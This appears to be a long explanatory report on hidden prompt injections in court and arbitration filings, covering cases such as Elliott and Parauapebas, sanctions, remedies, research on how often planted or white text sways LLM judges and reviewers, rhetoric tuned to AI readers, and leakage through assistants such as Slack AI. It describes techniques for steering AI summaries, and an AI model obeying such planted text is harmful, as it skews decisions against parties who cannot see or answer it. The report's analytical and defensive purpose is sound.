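The totals may also include some innocent files. After the judge's warning, Elliott hid jokes, which would count as hidden text but not as commands. If a lawyer unknowingly reused a template that contained hidden commands, the filing would count in both totals.

None of the five cases shows a hidden instruction changing a decision. Galileu blocked the text in Parauapebas, Connecticut's courts had no AI for it to influence, and Zanin said he used none. But these cases are weak evidence that such attempts fail, because they are the ones people caught in time to act. A successful attempt would produce a normal-looking summary, giving the judge no reason to search the file. The headline of Tavares's report quotes a description of the known cases as only "the tip of the iceberg". That could well be right, but nobody has measured how many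 attempts go undetected.

Brazil could audit its court filings for hidden text using Codex, a repository kept by its National Council of Justice, which in 2023 already held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents as plain text. An audit seems unlikely to find hidden text as easily as Sagin expects, because plain text has no colour or font size, so a hidden sentence looks the same as a visible one. Auditors could search for phrases addressed to an AI, but they might miss something like the 400 words of argument at the STF.

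A better study would take a random sample of the original files, compare the text stored in each with what a person sees on the page, and publish the number checked. That would show how common hidden text is. To test whether the text also works, a court could run its own assistant on filings known to contain it, with and without the hidden text, and compare the summaries. The STJ has at least 40 such filings it could use.

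## What should a court or tribunal do when it finds a hidden instruction?

A judge who finds a hidden instruction in a filing has to decide whether to punish the filer and whether the court needs to redo any of its work. Punishment is easier to decide, because judges in Connecticut and Brazil have held that hiding an instruction is wrong even if no AI system follows it. Undoing a decision that relied on an AI summary skewed by the instruction is harder, since the losing party will usually have to show that the instruction affected the decision.

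### A message the other side cannot answer

In *Elliott*, Judge Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the absent party can't reply. Berman quotes Spader describing a concealed message "to those who decide, or to the tools on which they rely". 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that Spader also asked readers to consider how improper it would be for a party to have an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial.

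The comparison fits the first case at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court especially well, because most of that hidden text was legal argument the opponent could have answered. It fits less well when the hidden text targets only the opponent's assistant, since no decision-maker receives the message. Spader's broader principle covers that situation. A filing is addressed to the court and the opponent, and both are entitled to assume they can see everything the filer wrote.

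Holland & Hart consider the comparison the most significant part of the order. One advantage of the comparison is that American judges already have guidance on improper contact. Under the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, a judge who accidentally receives such a communication must promptly notify the parties of its substance and let them respond. A judge who accepts Spader's comparison can do the same with hidden text.

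Spader couldn't base the sanction on harm, because his court had no AI for the text to influence. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote. His example was a concealed lie, which is improper even if its target never reads it. Punishing the attempt also spares a court from having to reconstruct what its software did with the text, and it keeps a filer from escaping a penalty because the court had a good filter.

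### Why Connecticut's new AI rule did not reach Elliott

Connecticut's judges published a rule on generative AI on 23 June 2026, about six weeks before the decision. It requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to check the citations, legal authorities and evidence it produces. Filers who don't can face penalties as severe as a default judgment, which means losing without a ruling on the merits, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

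The duty to verify covers the output of an AI tool, but Elliott hid an instruction in text that such a tool might read. A person could type a motion by hand, cite only real cases and still hide an instruction in it without breaching that duty. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority, its power to protect its own proceedings without a specific rule.

Another part of the rule did help Spader. Under the text quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026), everyone who files a document represents that they have made good-faith efforts to comply with the rules on AI. Bush and Gray report that Spader found Elliott's conduct incompatible with that representation. He also distinguished the case from *Tov Realty v. Suarez*, a Connecticut Supreme Court matter about invented citations, because Elliott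 had acted deliberately.

The judges seem to have had reason to foresee this kind of misuse when they made the rule, although Spader wrote that it "was hardly imagined" then. The guidance for judges in England and Wales had mentioned white text in 2025, and the Parauapebas judgment was already six weeks old.

Elsewhere in the United States, judges could also use Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which governs what people certify when they sign a filing. Bush and Gray add the professional duties of candour to the court and fairness to the opponent, but those bind only lawyers. Rule 11 doesn't apply to documents exchanged in discovery, so a court that found planted text in an exhibit that one side had produced in discovery would need a different basis for acting, such as its inherent authority.

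### Four Brazilian grounds

Brazilian judges have more written law to choose from. The Minas Gerais note by CIJMG argues that existing law already covers hidden commands.

| Ground | How it could apply | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-faith litigation | The filer distorts the facts, pursues an illegal aim or acts recklessly | A fine above 1% and below 10% of the claim's value |
| Act against the dignity of justice | The filer attacks the court's authority, much as in contempt of court | A fine of up to 20% |
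| Procedural fraud | The filer artificially alters something to mislead a judge or court expert | Criminal prosecution, with up to two years' detention |
| Professional misconduct | A lawyer breaches the profession's duties | Disciplinary proceedings at the bar |

The Parauapebas judge almost certainly fined the lawyers for an act against the dignity of justice, although some reports say it was for bad-faith litigation. An article in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), which cites the judgment page by page, gives the first ground. The fine was also exactly 10% and went to the federal government, whereas a bad-faith fine must be below 10% and goes to the opponent.

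The choice of ground matters because Brazil's procedural code exempts lawyers from this fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge decided that the exemption protects lawyers who are defending a client, however aggressively, and that sabotaging the court's tools is not defending a client. The CONPEDI article accepts this reasoning for Parauapebas but warns that judges could describe any conduct they dislike as falling outside a lawyer's work. It also cites the commentators Nunes, Pereira and Chalfun, who think the direct fine weakens a basic protection for lawyers. Their concern is reasonable, and a judge can address it by referring the lawyer to the bar and not imposing the fine unless a clearer law allows it.

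A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain. CIJMG says only that a hidden command could in theory amount to procedural fraud. The offence requires intent to mislead a judge or expert, which a prosecutor might struggle to prove if the text was meant for an opponent's AI assistant. It also applies to changes made while a case is pending, but the Parauapebas text was in the petition that opened the case.

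CIJMG's technical note distinguishes hiding a command, which is deliberate, from carelessness with AI, such as failing to check a citation to a case that a model invented. Both may lead to a bad-faith fine and a report to the bar, but only a hidden command also exposes the filer to the dignity-of-justice fine and a report to prosecutors. A court centre in the state of Acre endorsed the note in July, in Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

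This is a sensible way to scale penalties, but CIJMG treats hidden commands as inherently deliberate. A lawyer who unknowingly copied one from a template did not act deliberately, so a court still has to establish what the lawyer knew.

### Excuses and innocent explanations

Elliott told 404 Media that his "audit" could have only two outcomes, that the court used no AI and nobody would discover the text, or that an AI would encounter it and confirm that the court used one. 404 Media found a third when it gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott, and when the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. If a judge had adopted that ruling, Elliott would not have learned whether the court used AI. As Spader pointed out, Elliott could have raised his suspicion openly, where everyone could see and answer it.

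Elliott's defence that he was joking can apply only to his later filings. The jokes hidden in those filings weren't further attempts to manipulate an AI tool, but hiding them after a warning is a good reason to restrict how he files documents.

Aiming the hidden text only at the opponent's assistant doesn't excuse the filer either. Spader's ruling covers whatever tool "ANY reader of the filing might use", and the CONPEDI article notes that planted text can affect any system that processes the file. A litigant can't know which systems those will be. The intended target may still matter to a criminal charge or to the size of a penalty.

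Many files contain hidden text for ordinary reasons:

- Scanning software often puts an invisible layer of text behind the picture of a page so that people can search it.
- Accessibility tags describe images for blind readers who use screen-reading software.
- Drafts can leave behind comments, deleted sentences or tiny automatic footers.

Bush and Gray recommend inspecting the file after an alert without assuming an attack. Alcântara (2026), in *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais*, suggests considering whether that kind of hidden text has a legitimate use, its wording, and whether the same pattern appears in the filer's other documents. The wording is usually the best clue, because a scanner may misread a sentence on the page but won't add an order telling an AI to favour the claimant. The court may need earlier drafts or the template to find out who inserted a command.

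Alcântara also notes that text hidden by accident can distort an assistant's output as much as text hidden on purpose. A court should therefore correct any affected summary before deciding whether anyone is to blame.

### What to do first

When the CONPEDI article was written in May, Brazil had no national procedure for courts that find a hidden instruction. According to the article, the country lacked rules on preserving the files, freezing the software version, rerunning the tool under controlled conditions and letting both sides examine the technical evidence. A technical note from June, CNJ (2026), sets out initial measures against such manipulation but doesn't change the procedural code.

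The available advice and the decided cases support the following order. Some of it is only practice so far.

| Step | Recommendation | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the original file, the tool's output and any logs | Bush and Gray advise companies to preserve prompts and logs | Each Brazilian court improvises |
| Tell both sides | Follows from the American judicial code if the text counts as an ex parte communication | Spader described the text in an order to both parties |
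| Read the affected documents again without the tool | Follows from general advice that judges should read the documents themselves | Not needed in Connecticut, where no tool had read the filing |
| Hear the filer before deciding on a penalty | CIJMG recommends asking the party first | Spader held a hearing |
| Decide the claim separately from the penalty | An inference from the two cases | The Parauapebas worker won part of the claim, and Elliott's case continues |

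The court should preserve the file before anyone tries to reveal the hidden text. Changing the colour of the words, as the Parauapebas judge did, shows them clearly to the parties. But saving that change alters the file's digital fingerprint, so it is safer to work on a copy.

Rereading without the tool should cover every document that was in the assistant's input, because text in one side's exhibit can distort a summary of the other side's defence. Deleting the planted sentence and asking for a new summary is quicker but a poor substitute, because there may be a second planted passage, and staff who have already read the steered summary may not notice what it left out.

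A CIJMG note advises judges to ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt, and to warn of the consequences, before imposing the dignity-of-justice fine. The note also includes a model instruction for judges' AI assistants that contradicts this advice. Under that instruction, an assistant that detects an injection drafts a section condemning the party and setting the maximum fine before the party has been heard, even though the alert could be a false alarm caused by a scan. Elsewhere, the note forbids judges to delegate the assessment of evidence to AI. An assistant should report the passage and where it is, and leave the penalty to the judge.

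An arbitral tribunal can follow the same steps, but it has fewer ways to punish. It usually can't fine a lawyer, though it may order the responsible party to pay more of the costs, or it may give that party's evidence less weight. Reporting the lawyer to the bar could conflict with the confidentiality of the case.

If an arbitrator's own AI assistant found the hidden instruction, telling the parties about it means revealing that the arbitrator used one. An arbitrator who had not disclosed this might prefer to correct the summary quietly. But the parties could not then check the correction, and it would look much worse if they learned of it after the award.

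### If the decision relied on a steered summary

No public case has tested this situation. Alcântara argues that a Brazilian judgment could be void because national rules require human supervision of AI in courts. A judge cannot guard against a bias without knowing it exists, so the planted text prevents the supervision that the rules require.

The CONPEDI article goes further and treats a successful, undetected injection as proof that the judge failed to supervise the tool. This is too harsh, because even a careful reviewer can miss an injection. The arbitrator in the earlier example checked every reference in the summary and still missed the limitation defence.

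Both versions of the argument face the same obstacle, which is that Brazilian courts generally don't annul a step in a case unless it harmed a party. The Parauapebas judge could punish the attempt without finding any harm, but someone asking for a new judgment would need to show that the hidden text affected the result. If the judge read the original documents and reached the same conclusion, the text probably made no difference. A party that hid the text also shouldn't get a new judgment by revealing it after losing, and Brazilian procedure bars parties from relying on a defect they caused.

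The easiest remedy is an ordinary appeal, in which other judges can read the documents for themselves. Once a judgment is final, Brazil allows an action to rescind it if it resulted from the winning party's deceit, normally within two years. In American federal courts, a motion to set aside a judgment because of an opponent's fraud must normally be filed within one year.

Arbitration awards are harder to undo because courts don't usually reconsider whether the arbitrator was right. The losing party can ask a court where the arbitration took place to set the award aside, and can ask courts in other countries not to enforce it. Under the New York Convention, the treaty that governs enforcement in most countries, a court may refuse to enforce an award if a party was unable to present its case or if enforcement would violate public policy.

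If the hospital owner loses because the arbitrator never considered its limitation defence, it could argue that a right to present a case serves no purpose when the tribunal never considers an argument that could have defeated the whole claim. The contractor would reply that the owner did present its case, since it filed all 60 pages, but the owner's argument is better. Courts interpret the treaty's exceptions narrowly, but these facts would be strong. English law offers a more direct route, because a court can intervene if a tribunal's failure to deal with an issue put to it causes substantial injustice.

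American law allows a court to set aside an award obtained by "corruption, fraud, or undue means". Planted text seems to fit, but courts usually ask whether the losing party could have discovered the fraud earlier with reasonable care. The contractor might argue that the owner had the contractor's exhibits for months and could have checked them for hidden text. That argument gets stronger as these attacks receive more publicity. The owner also has only three months after the award to begin its challenge, or normally 28 days in England.

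*LaPaglia v. Valve* involves a related complaint about an arbitrator's use of AI. LaPaglia, a customer of the video-game company Valve, lost an arbitration and asked a federal court in California in April 2025 to set the award aside. The petition alleged that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by handing part of his job to ChatGPT, even though the parties had agreed only to a decision by a human arbitrator.

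That argument is strongest when an AI writes the reasoning or chooses the winner, and weaker when an arbitrator uses an assistant to summarise a file but decides personally, even if the summary was wrong. Nobody in *LaPaglia* alleged that a party had planted text, so even a ruling in LaPaglia's favour would not settle what happens to an award based on a summary influenced by such text.

The petition also shows how hard it is to prove AI use from the outside. It relied on clues such as the speed of the award, supposed facts that were not in the evidence, and a chatbot's assessment that a passage looked machine-written. Human arbitrators can also write quickly and make mistakes, and chatbots are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text.

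Better evidence may not exist. According to the CONPEDI article, litigants in Brazil usually don't know which AI system a court uses or at what stage, and judges don't have to record their use of outside generative tools. Alcântara advises losing parties who see signs of AI use to request the processing logs, but a court can't recover records that nobody kept. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes a dispute over an expert witness in which a US federal court ordered a plaintiff to hand over the expert's AI prompts. The plaintiff replied that the prompts did not exist, and the court suspended the order while it considered the objection.

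The losing party could run the planted document through the product the arbitrator used, but the provider may have changed the model, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A new run might show that the hidden instruction can steer a summary, but it wouldn't show what the arbitrator's summary contained.

The hospital owner may not need to prove any of this. It can compare paragraphs 112 to 118 of its defence with the award to show that the arbitrator never decided the point, whether or not an AI was involved. A party whose arguments all appear in the award, but in a weakened form, can't point to an omission in this way.

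## How easily can a decision-maker's tool be swayed?

Researchers usually measure how easily a tool can be swayed by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its aim. The rate means little unless they also run the same cases without the attack. Suppose a tool decides 200 invented cases and side A wins 100. The researchers then plant text favouring side A in the same 200 files, and side A wins 130. Its share of wins has risen by 15 percentage points, from 50% to 65%.

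The same results can produce more dramatic numbers. A careless report might give the success rate as 65% because side A won 130 of the 200 cases, although it would have won 100 of those anyway. Another might count only the 100 cases that side A originally lost and report 30%, because the text reversed 30 of them.

### Tests on scores and verdicts

Most of the experiments use LLM judges, language models that score a text or choose between texts. Despite the name, they usually grade the work of other AI systems. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 works on the security of LLM judges, selected from 863. It includes recent preprints only if an author had more than 5,000 citations, so it may miss good work by newcomers.

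The survey also reports that some LLM judges favour a text because of where it comes in the order, regardless of its quality. A tribunal's tool that always reads the claimant's documents first could therefore treat the parties unequally even if neither tries to manipulate it.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four kinds of planted text on five models. The models graded 50 items from each of four tasks, such as choosing the better answer to a question or reviewing code. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or changed a verdict.

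| Model (release year) | Plain instruction succeeded | Plain instruction changed the verdict | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B (2025) | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B (2025) | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B (2024) | 60.1% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The two large commercial models resisted attacks best, but a plain instruction still changed Claude 3 Opus's verdict in about one in six trials. Verdicts were harder to change than scores, which is mildly reassuring for tools that compare two sides. Attacks worked less often on code review than on questions of preference, perhaps because code is easier to check objectively.

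With 200 trials per model, the margin of error on these figures should be six or seven points either way, not the three to five that the paper gives. The researchers compared each result with a run that had no planted text, but they describe no control in which they added harmless text. Adding any text, even harmless text, may have caused some of the changes.

A second paper from the same group, *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025), included that control. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, had to choose the better of two answers. Random text reversed the choice in 1.2–1.5% of trials and a plain request reversed it in just over 5%, so about a quarter of the plain request's apparent success may be noise. The most successful attack reversed it in 31–32%, but the researchers had tuned its text using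 the model's internal probabilities. A litigant would rarely have that access to a tribunal's tool.

A plain instruction changed the verdict in 43% of trials on one small model in the first paper and in about 5% on two models of similar size in the second. The papers used different tasks and wording, so a single success rate quoted for "LLM judges" probably reflects the details of one experiment.

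Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on exam files containing sums as easy as 1 + 2. They added an instruction to give a particular answer, in either white or ordinary black text. GPT-4o answered correctly without the instruction but followed the white-text version every time. Three models that reason step by step before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) almost never followed it.

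Instructions in black text worked better than those in white. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white instruction on single questions but usually followed the same words in black, probably because its software never passed the white text to the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also followed some of the black instructions. A court that checks only for hidden text could therefore miss a visible instruction on page 70 of a petition. The paper shows only one answer per model and question, so readers can't tell from it how often any of this happens.

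How well a tool resists hidden instructions depends heavily on which model its provider chose, even among recent models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to AI conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised the score in 76% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5% for GPT-5.4. Both models were recent when the study came out in May.

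The models also tended to overrate weak papers when nobody had planted anything in them. If they do the same with legal arguments, a tool could make a weak case look closer to a strong one than it is.

### Tests on legal decisions

With clean files, recent models apply the law very consistently. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed her damages. Kansas law would cap part of them at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000. The model received both sides' written arguments and the full text of the cases and statutes they cited.

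GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither was swayed by which party the file made more likeable. The 200 runs were 25 repeats of eight versions of one case, so they show consistency more than breadth. The judges applied Nebraska law in 69% of cases, though it was correct in only 54%. Posner and Saran think some judges may have avoided the cap because it seemed unjust.

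In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study of a war-crimes case by the same researchers, GPT-4o and most other models also disregarded sympathy for the defendant, though it influenced human judges. Models that play jurors seem to behave differently. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors kept their early impressions, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt. The role a provider assigns to its model may therefore affect what can sway it. A tool instructed to apply the law is probably hard to sway with an appeal to sympathy.

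A decision-maker's tool may be much easier to mislead with false law. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether a new regulation repeals an old one. Seven models answered them without sources, with the genuine legal texts, and with subtly altered texts. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

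| Model | No source | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Gemini's 14% means the altered texts led it to wrong answers, including on many questions it could answer from memory. The altered texts contained no instructions and never stated the wrong answer outright, and the researchers had told the models they could discount misleading material. A smaller version of GPT-OSS saw its score fall from 88.4% to 35.7% when only a fifth of the passages were altered.

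The models that made the best use of genuine texts were generally the most misled by false ones. This fits Posner and Saran's result, because a tool that faithfully applies the law in its file will also apply a doctored version. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The test was also harsher than most disputes because the models had no genuine copy for comparison. A person with only an altered statute might make the same mistakes. In arbitration, the parties commonly file copies of the laws they rely on, but the opponent can look up the official text, so falsifying a public law is riskier than falsifying a private contract or a site diary.

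Planted opinions can also mislead a legal model. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, including Farui, which specialises in law, could identify the crime in Chinese criminal cases from four similar offences. On one set of 3,323 cases, Farui was right 84.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when the researchers added a sentence saying that a schoolchild thought the defendant had committed one of the other crimes, and to 55.5% when the sentence attributed that opinion to a legal professional.

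A human judge might reasonably give some weight to a professional's view, but not to a schoolchild's. LLaMA 3 had a different weakness. Its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 43.2% when the case file mentioned that the defendant had committed a similar crime before, which has no bearing on the current charge under Chinese law.

All five models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest. The type of error still matters because case files contain many opinions from people with impressive titles, including each side's expert witnesses.

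### From a test to a case file

An attack success rate from a one-page exam doesn't carry over directly to a 200,000-page arbitration. In a large case, planted text has to reach the model to have any effect, and retrieval may never select it. But a long file also gives the tool many more choices about what to include, and planted text could affect any of them. It is hard to say which effect is larger without testing real tools on long files. Posner and Saran used full briefs and authorities but planted nothing in them.

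The experiments also measure outcomes that are easy to count, such as a changed score, verdict or multiple-choice answer. In the earlier example, the arbitrator received a summary that was accurate but left out the limitation defence. That omission would not count as a successful attack in any of these tests unless the final verdict also changed.

A real dispute has an opponent with a reason to object, a safeguard that most of the tests lack. The AI reviewers of research papers saw only the authors' account, but in a dispute a reply brief may directly contradict a planted claim. An opponent helps less against a hidden instruction, because they can't answer text they haven't noticed.

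Results for older models are still relevant because courts don't always use the newest ones. The builders of STJ Logos, the assistant at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, used GPT-4o, the model that obeyed every white-text instruction in the exam files. The court says its systems have barriers against such commands, and these barriers may well work. But a court should test the model and software it runs rather than rely on results for a newer model.

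Blunt instructions probably fail most of the time against the best current models, but not often enough for a court. Even GPT-5.4's rate of 9.5%, the better of the two results from May, would affect roughly one targeted file in ten if it carried over to legal filings.

### The person who reads the summary

Nearly all these experiments stop at the model's answer, whereas a judge or arbitrator is supposed to check the tool's work. The protection this offers depends entirely on how people use the tool's summaries. Suppose planted text distorts 20 of 200 summaries. If the judges notice 15, five decisions are at risk, a quarter of the number implied by the attack success rate. If they notice none, all 20 are at risk.

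People's judgments tend to drift towards the first figure or opinion they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A draft that a decision-maker reads before the file could easily have this effect. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which optional feedback from a language model led 27% of reviewers at an AI conference to revise their assessments. The study shows that a model can change an expert's work without making the decision, though it doesn't show that the reviewers were misled, since the feedback may have been right.

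Cain, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Mealey's International Arbitration Report*, mention two US federal judges who confirmed issuing orders that contained AI-invented material the lawyers had not introduced. The material got through even though an invented authority is among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone can look it up, and is much easier to spot than a missing argument.

Cain and colleagues also describe a more careful user, a British tax judge named McNall. He disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. This is good practice, and the disclosure lets the parties object. But an accurate summary can leave something out, so a judge has to return to the documents.

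Returning to the documents takes up time the tool was meant to save. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which AI tools raised law students' productivity by about 30% to more than 100%, depending on the task. A judge who reads every original after reading the summary may lose much of that gain.

Brazil's National Council of Justice has warned that review can become a formality in busy courts, and the workload of the Superior Court of Justice makes this plausible. The court has 33 justices, so even 300,000 cases a year would mean about 9,000 for each of them, or roughly 40 every working day. No justice can read 40 complete files a day, with or without AI. Staff already prepare much of the work, so it is fairer to compare an AI summary with a hurried assistant's summary than with the work of a judge who has unlimited time.

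Researchers could measure how summaries affect judges by giving similar groups of judges the same case file with no summary, an accurate summary, or a summary that omits one argument, then counting how many decisions address that argument. Some groups should have an hour and others a day, to show whether time pressure makes judges rely on the summary without properly checking it against the file.

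Such a study would need many judges, because judges disagree even without AI. In the car-accident case, they split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. If a tool changed a few judges' answers, nobody could tell from any single decision.

### Writing for the machine

A lawyer can also influence a tool without hiding anything. The American Arbitration Association offers arbitrators a tool called WebFile AI Assist, which summarises the parties' filings. Cain and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Haynes Boone, expect lawyers to respond by structuring their submissions so that AI systems can summarise them properly. They think lawyers probably should do this, because it serves their clients.

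They also suggest running a draft through a legal AI product, such as Harvey or Legora, to see whether the summary picks up the issues that help the client. They compare this to American jury research, which studies how jurors react to arguments, and expect a similar literature to develop on how to write for AI.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing style affects how AI reviewers judge research papers. An AI rewrote 120 papers in different styles while keeping the scientific content, and five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the resulting 4,080 versions. How prominently a paper presented its evidence had the largest effect, moving the chance of a weak accept by 13 percentage points on average. How boldly it claimed to be novel also mattered, but fancier vocabulary made little difference.

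Rewriting did not reliably raise scores. Some rewrites lowered the score, and the same change could help with one reviewer and hurt with another. Stricter instructions made the reviewers harsher by 1.36 points on average, but did not consistently make them less sensitive to style. The rewriting software could also change tables and how results were presented, so part of the effect may come from small changes in substance.

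Thirteen points could decide a close case if legal tools react the same way. But human readers also respond to presentation, and it isn't considered cheating for a lawyer to put the best evidence first. Good headings and a clear opening help the judge, the opponent and the tool. The opponent can read the document, answer it and write just as clearly.

One objection is that a model may respond to features that a human reader wouldn't notice or care about. A lawyer who tests many drafts might choose wording because it sways the tool, even though it adds nothing to the argument. The opponent could read that wording but wouldn't know why it was chosen. Richer parties could also afford more testing, which would be especially useful if they knew which product the arbitrator uses.

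Advocacy must be visible to be honest, but visibility alone doesn't make it honest. Judge Spader's comparison with secret messages to a court explains why hidden text is wrong, but not what to do about a visible sentence that tells any AI reader to treat a disputed point as agreed. The opponent can see that sentence and object to it, but if nobody notices it in a long filing, it may work as well as a hidden one.

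Addressing an AI reviewer in a document isn't wrong in itself. In their tests on contracts, Heimann and colleagues included a sentence asking any AI reviewer to mention the contract's effective date. They classed this request for an extra, accurate fact as benign, and separated it from instructions about what to conclude, what to leave out or which passage to rely on.

That suggests a lawyer is engaging in advocacy when helping the tool report the filing accurately, and in manipulation when trying to make it report something a careful reader of the whole file would not find, or omit something such a reader would find.

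| Practice | Can the opponent see it? | Which side of the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear headings and a short summary at the start | Yes | Advocacy |
| Testing a draft to find arguments that an assistant misses | Only the finished text | Advocacy, if the changes make the summary more accurate |
| Choosing wording because it makes an assistant play down the other side's case | Only the finished text | Manipulation, but very hard to prove |
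| An open request that AI readers include a correct date | Yes | Harmless |
| An open instruction to treat a disputed claim as settled | Yes, if they notice it | Manipulation |
| Hidden argument or instructions | No | Manipulation |

The practice in the third row is the hardest to prove, because the evidence would be in the lawyer's private drafts, which a court will rarely see. A tribunal can do more by making the practice less useful. If it shows both parties the summaries it relies on, each can point out omissions, whatever their cause.

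Cain and colleagues raise the simpler possibility of each party putting a usable executive summary at the front of any long submission. The lawyers would still write it to win, but the arbitrator would know who wrote it and read it as one side's account. That is harder to do with a summary that seems to come from a neutral machine.

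## How can confidential material escape through an assistant?

Confidential material can escape from an AI assistant by accident or by theft. It escapes by accident when the system fails to keep matters separate and facts from one case appear in work on another, which is called cross-matter leakage. It is stolen when someone plants a document that makes the assistant send data to an outsider. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who found and reported flaws, so it is better evidence of possible thefts than of actual ones.

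### Facts that cross between matters

The permission filter that keeps matters apart in a law firm's shared search index can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm bars a lawyer from the hospital owner's matter on Tuesday because they used to work for the contractor. If the index last copied the firm's permissions on Monday, the lawyer's assistant can still find passages from the owner's memo. An assistant can also expose the memo's contents by saving a summary in a general folder, where the summary may take on the folder's looser permissions.

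Both examples are inferred from how search software works. The closest test result comes from Slack, a workplace chat service. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that an attacker could post a message in a public channel and use it to extract material from private channels they couldn't open. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in finding such flaws, but it reported this one to Slack. The attack can work even when the permission filter does, because the employee using the assistant may be entitled to see both the public message and the private material. A law firm similarly mixes outside and private material when it indexes the opponent's documents alongside its own advice.

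Wrong access rights have already exposed one law firm's files. Filevine sells case-management software with an AI assistant. In October 2025 a researcher found that one of the company's websites gave out a key to a law firm's entire online file store without requiring a password. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool*, Schapiro (2025) describes searching the store for "confidential", getting nearly 100,000 results, then stopping and telling Filevine. The company confirmed on 21 November that it had fixed the problem.

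The word appears at the bottom of many ordinary emails, so the number of results isn't a count of secret documents. But the key had administrator rights over everything in the store, which Schapiro believes included documents protected by court orders. Only one firm was affected. Schapiro says the system was not in live use, but it held a working key to real files.

Filevine's fault was a lack of access control, a type of mistake much older than AI, and nobody had to trick a language model to get in. Assistants can make such mistakes more harmful because firms connect them to so much data. According to Filevine's own announcement, published in Utah Business as *Filevine Unveils New Groundbreaking AI Legal Assistant* (2025), lawyers could chat with all of their matter data, including internal notes, settlement histories and checks for conflicts of interest.

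Staff can also expose files by accident when they build apps with AI tools. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with such tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Some of the tools made apps public by default, so a paralegal who used one to build a searchable timeline of a case could publish it unintentionally.

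An assistant's saved memory can leak confidential material even when it works as designed, because the assistant usually stores notes by user, while a duty of confidentiality applies to a particular case. For example, an arbitrator might tell an assistant in one case that an expert's analysis of delays was unreliable. Months later, the same expert appears in another case, and the assistant uses its notes to describe the new report as doubtful. The parties to the second case can't answer this criticism because it comes from a file they have never seen.

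Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports flaws in ChatGPT that could have let attackers steal users' private data, which is a different problem from an assistant mixing up one user's cases.

A caching bug can send a user's data to a stranger. A cache is a temporary copy of data that software keeps to avoid doing the same work twice. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said that the first message of some new conversations may also have been visible. A title like "Hospital settlement, minimum 3 million" could be enough to ruin a negotiation.

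A provider may log users' questions, and the passages its software sent to the model, to trace faults or investigate misuse. These logs last longer than caches and contain extracts from the case file, but they are outside the firm's own permission system. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists stored prompts, weak access controls and badly configured connections between programs among the ways that police AI tools in England and Wales could expose information. It presents these as risks, not as incidents that have occurred. It also says that a judge might exclude prosecution evidence if a leak had made the trial unfair.

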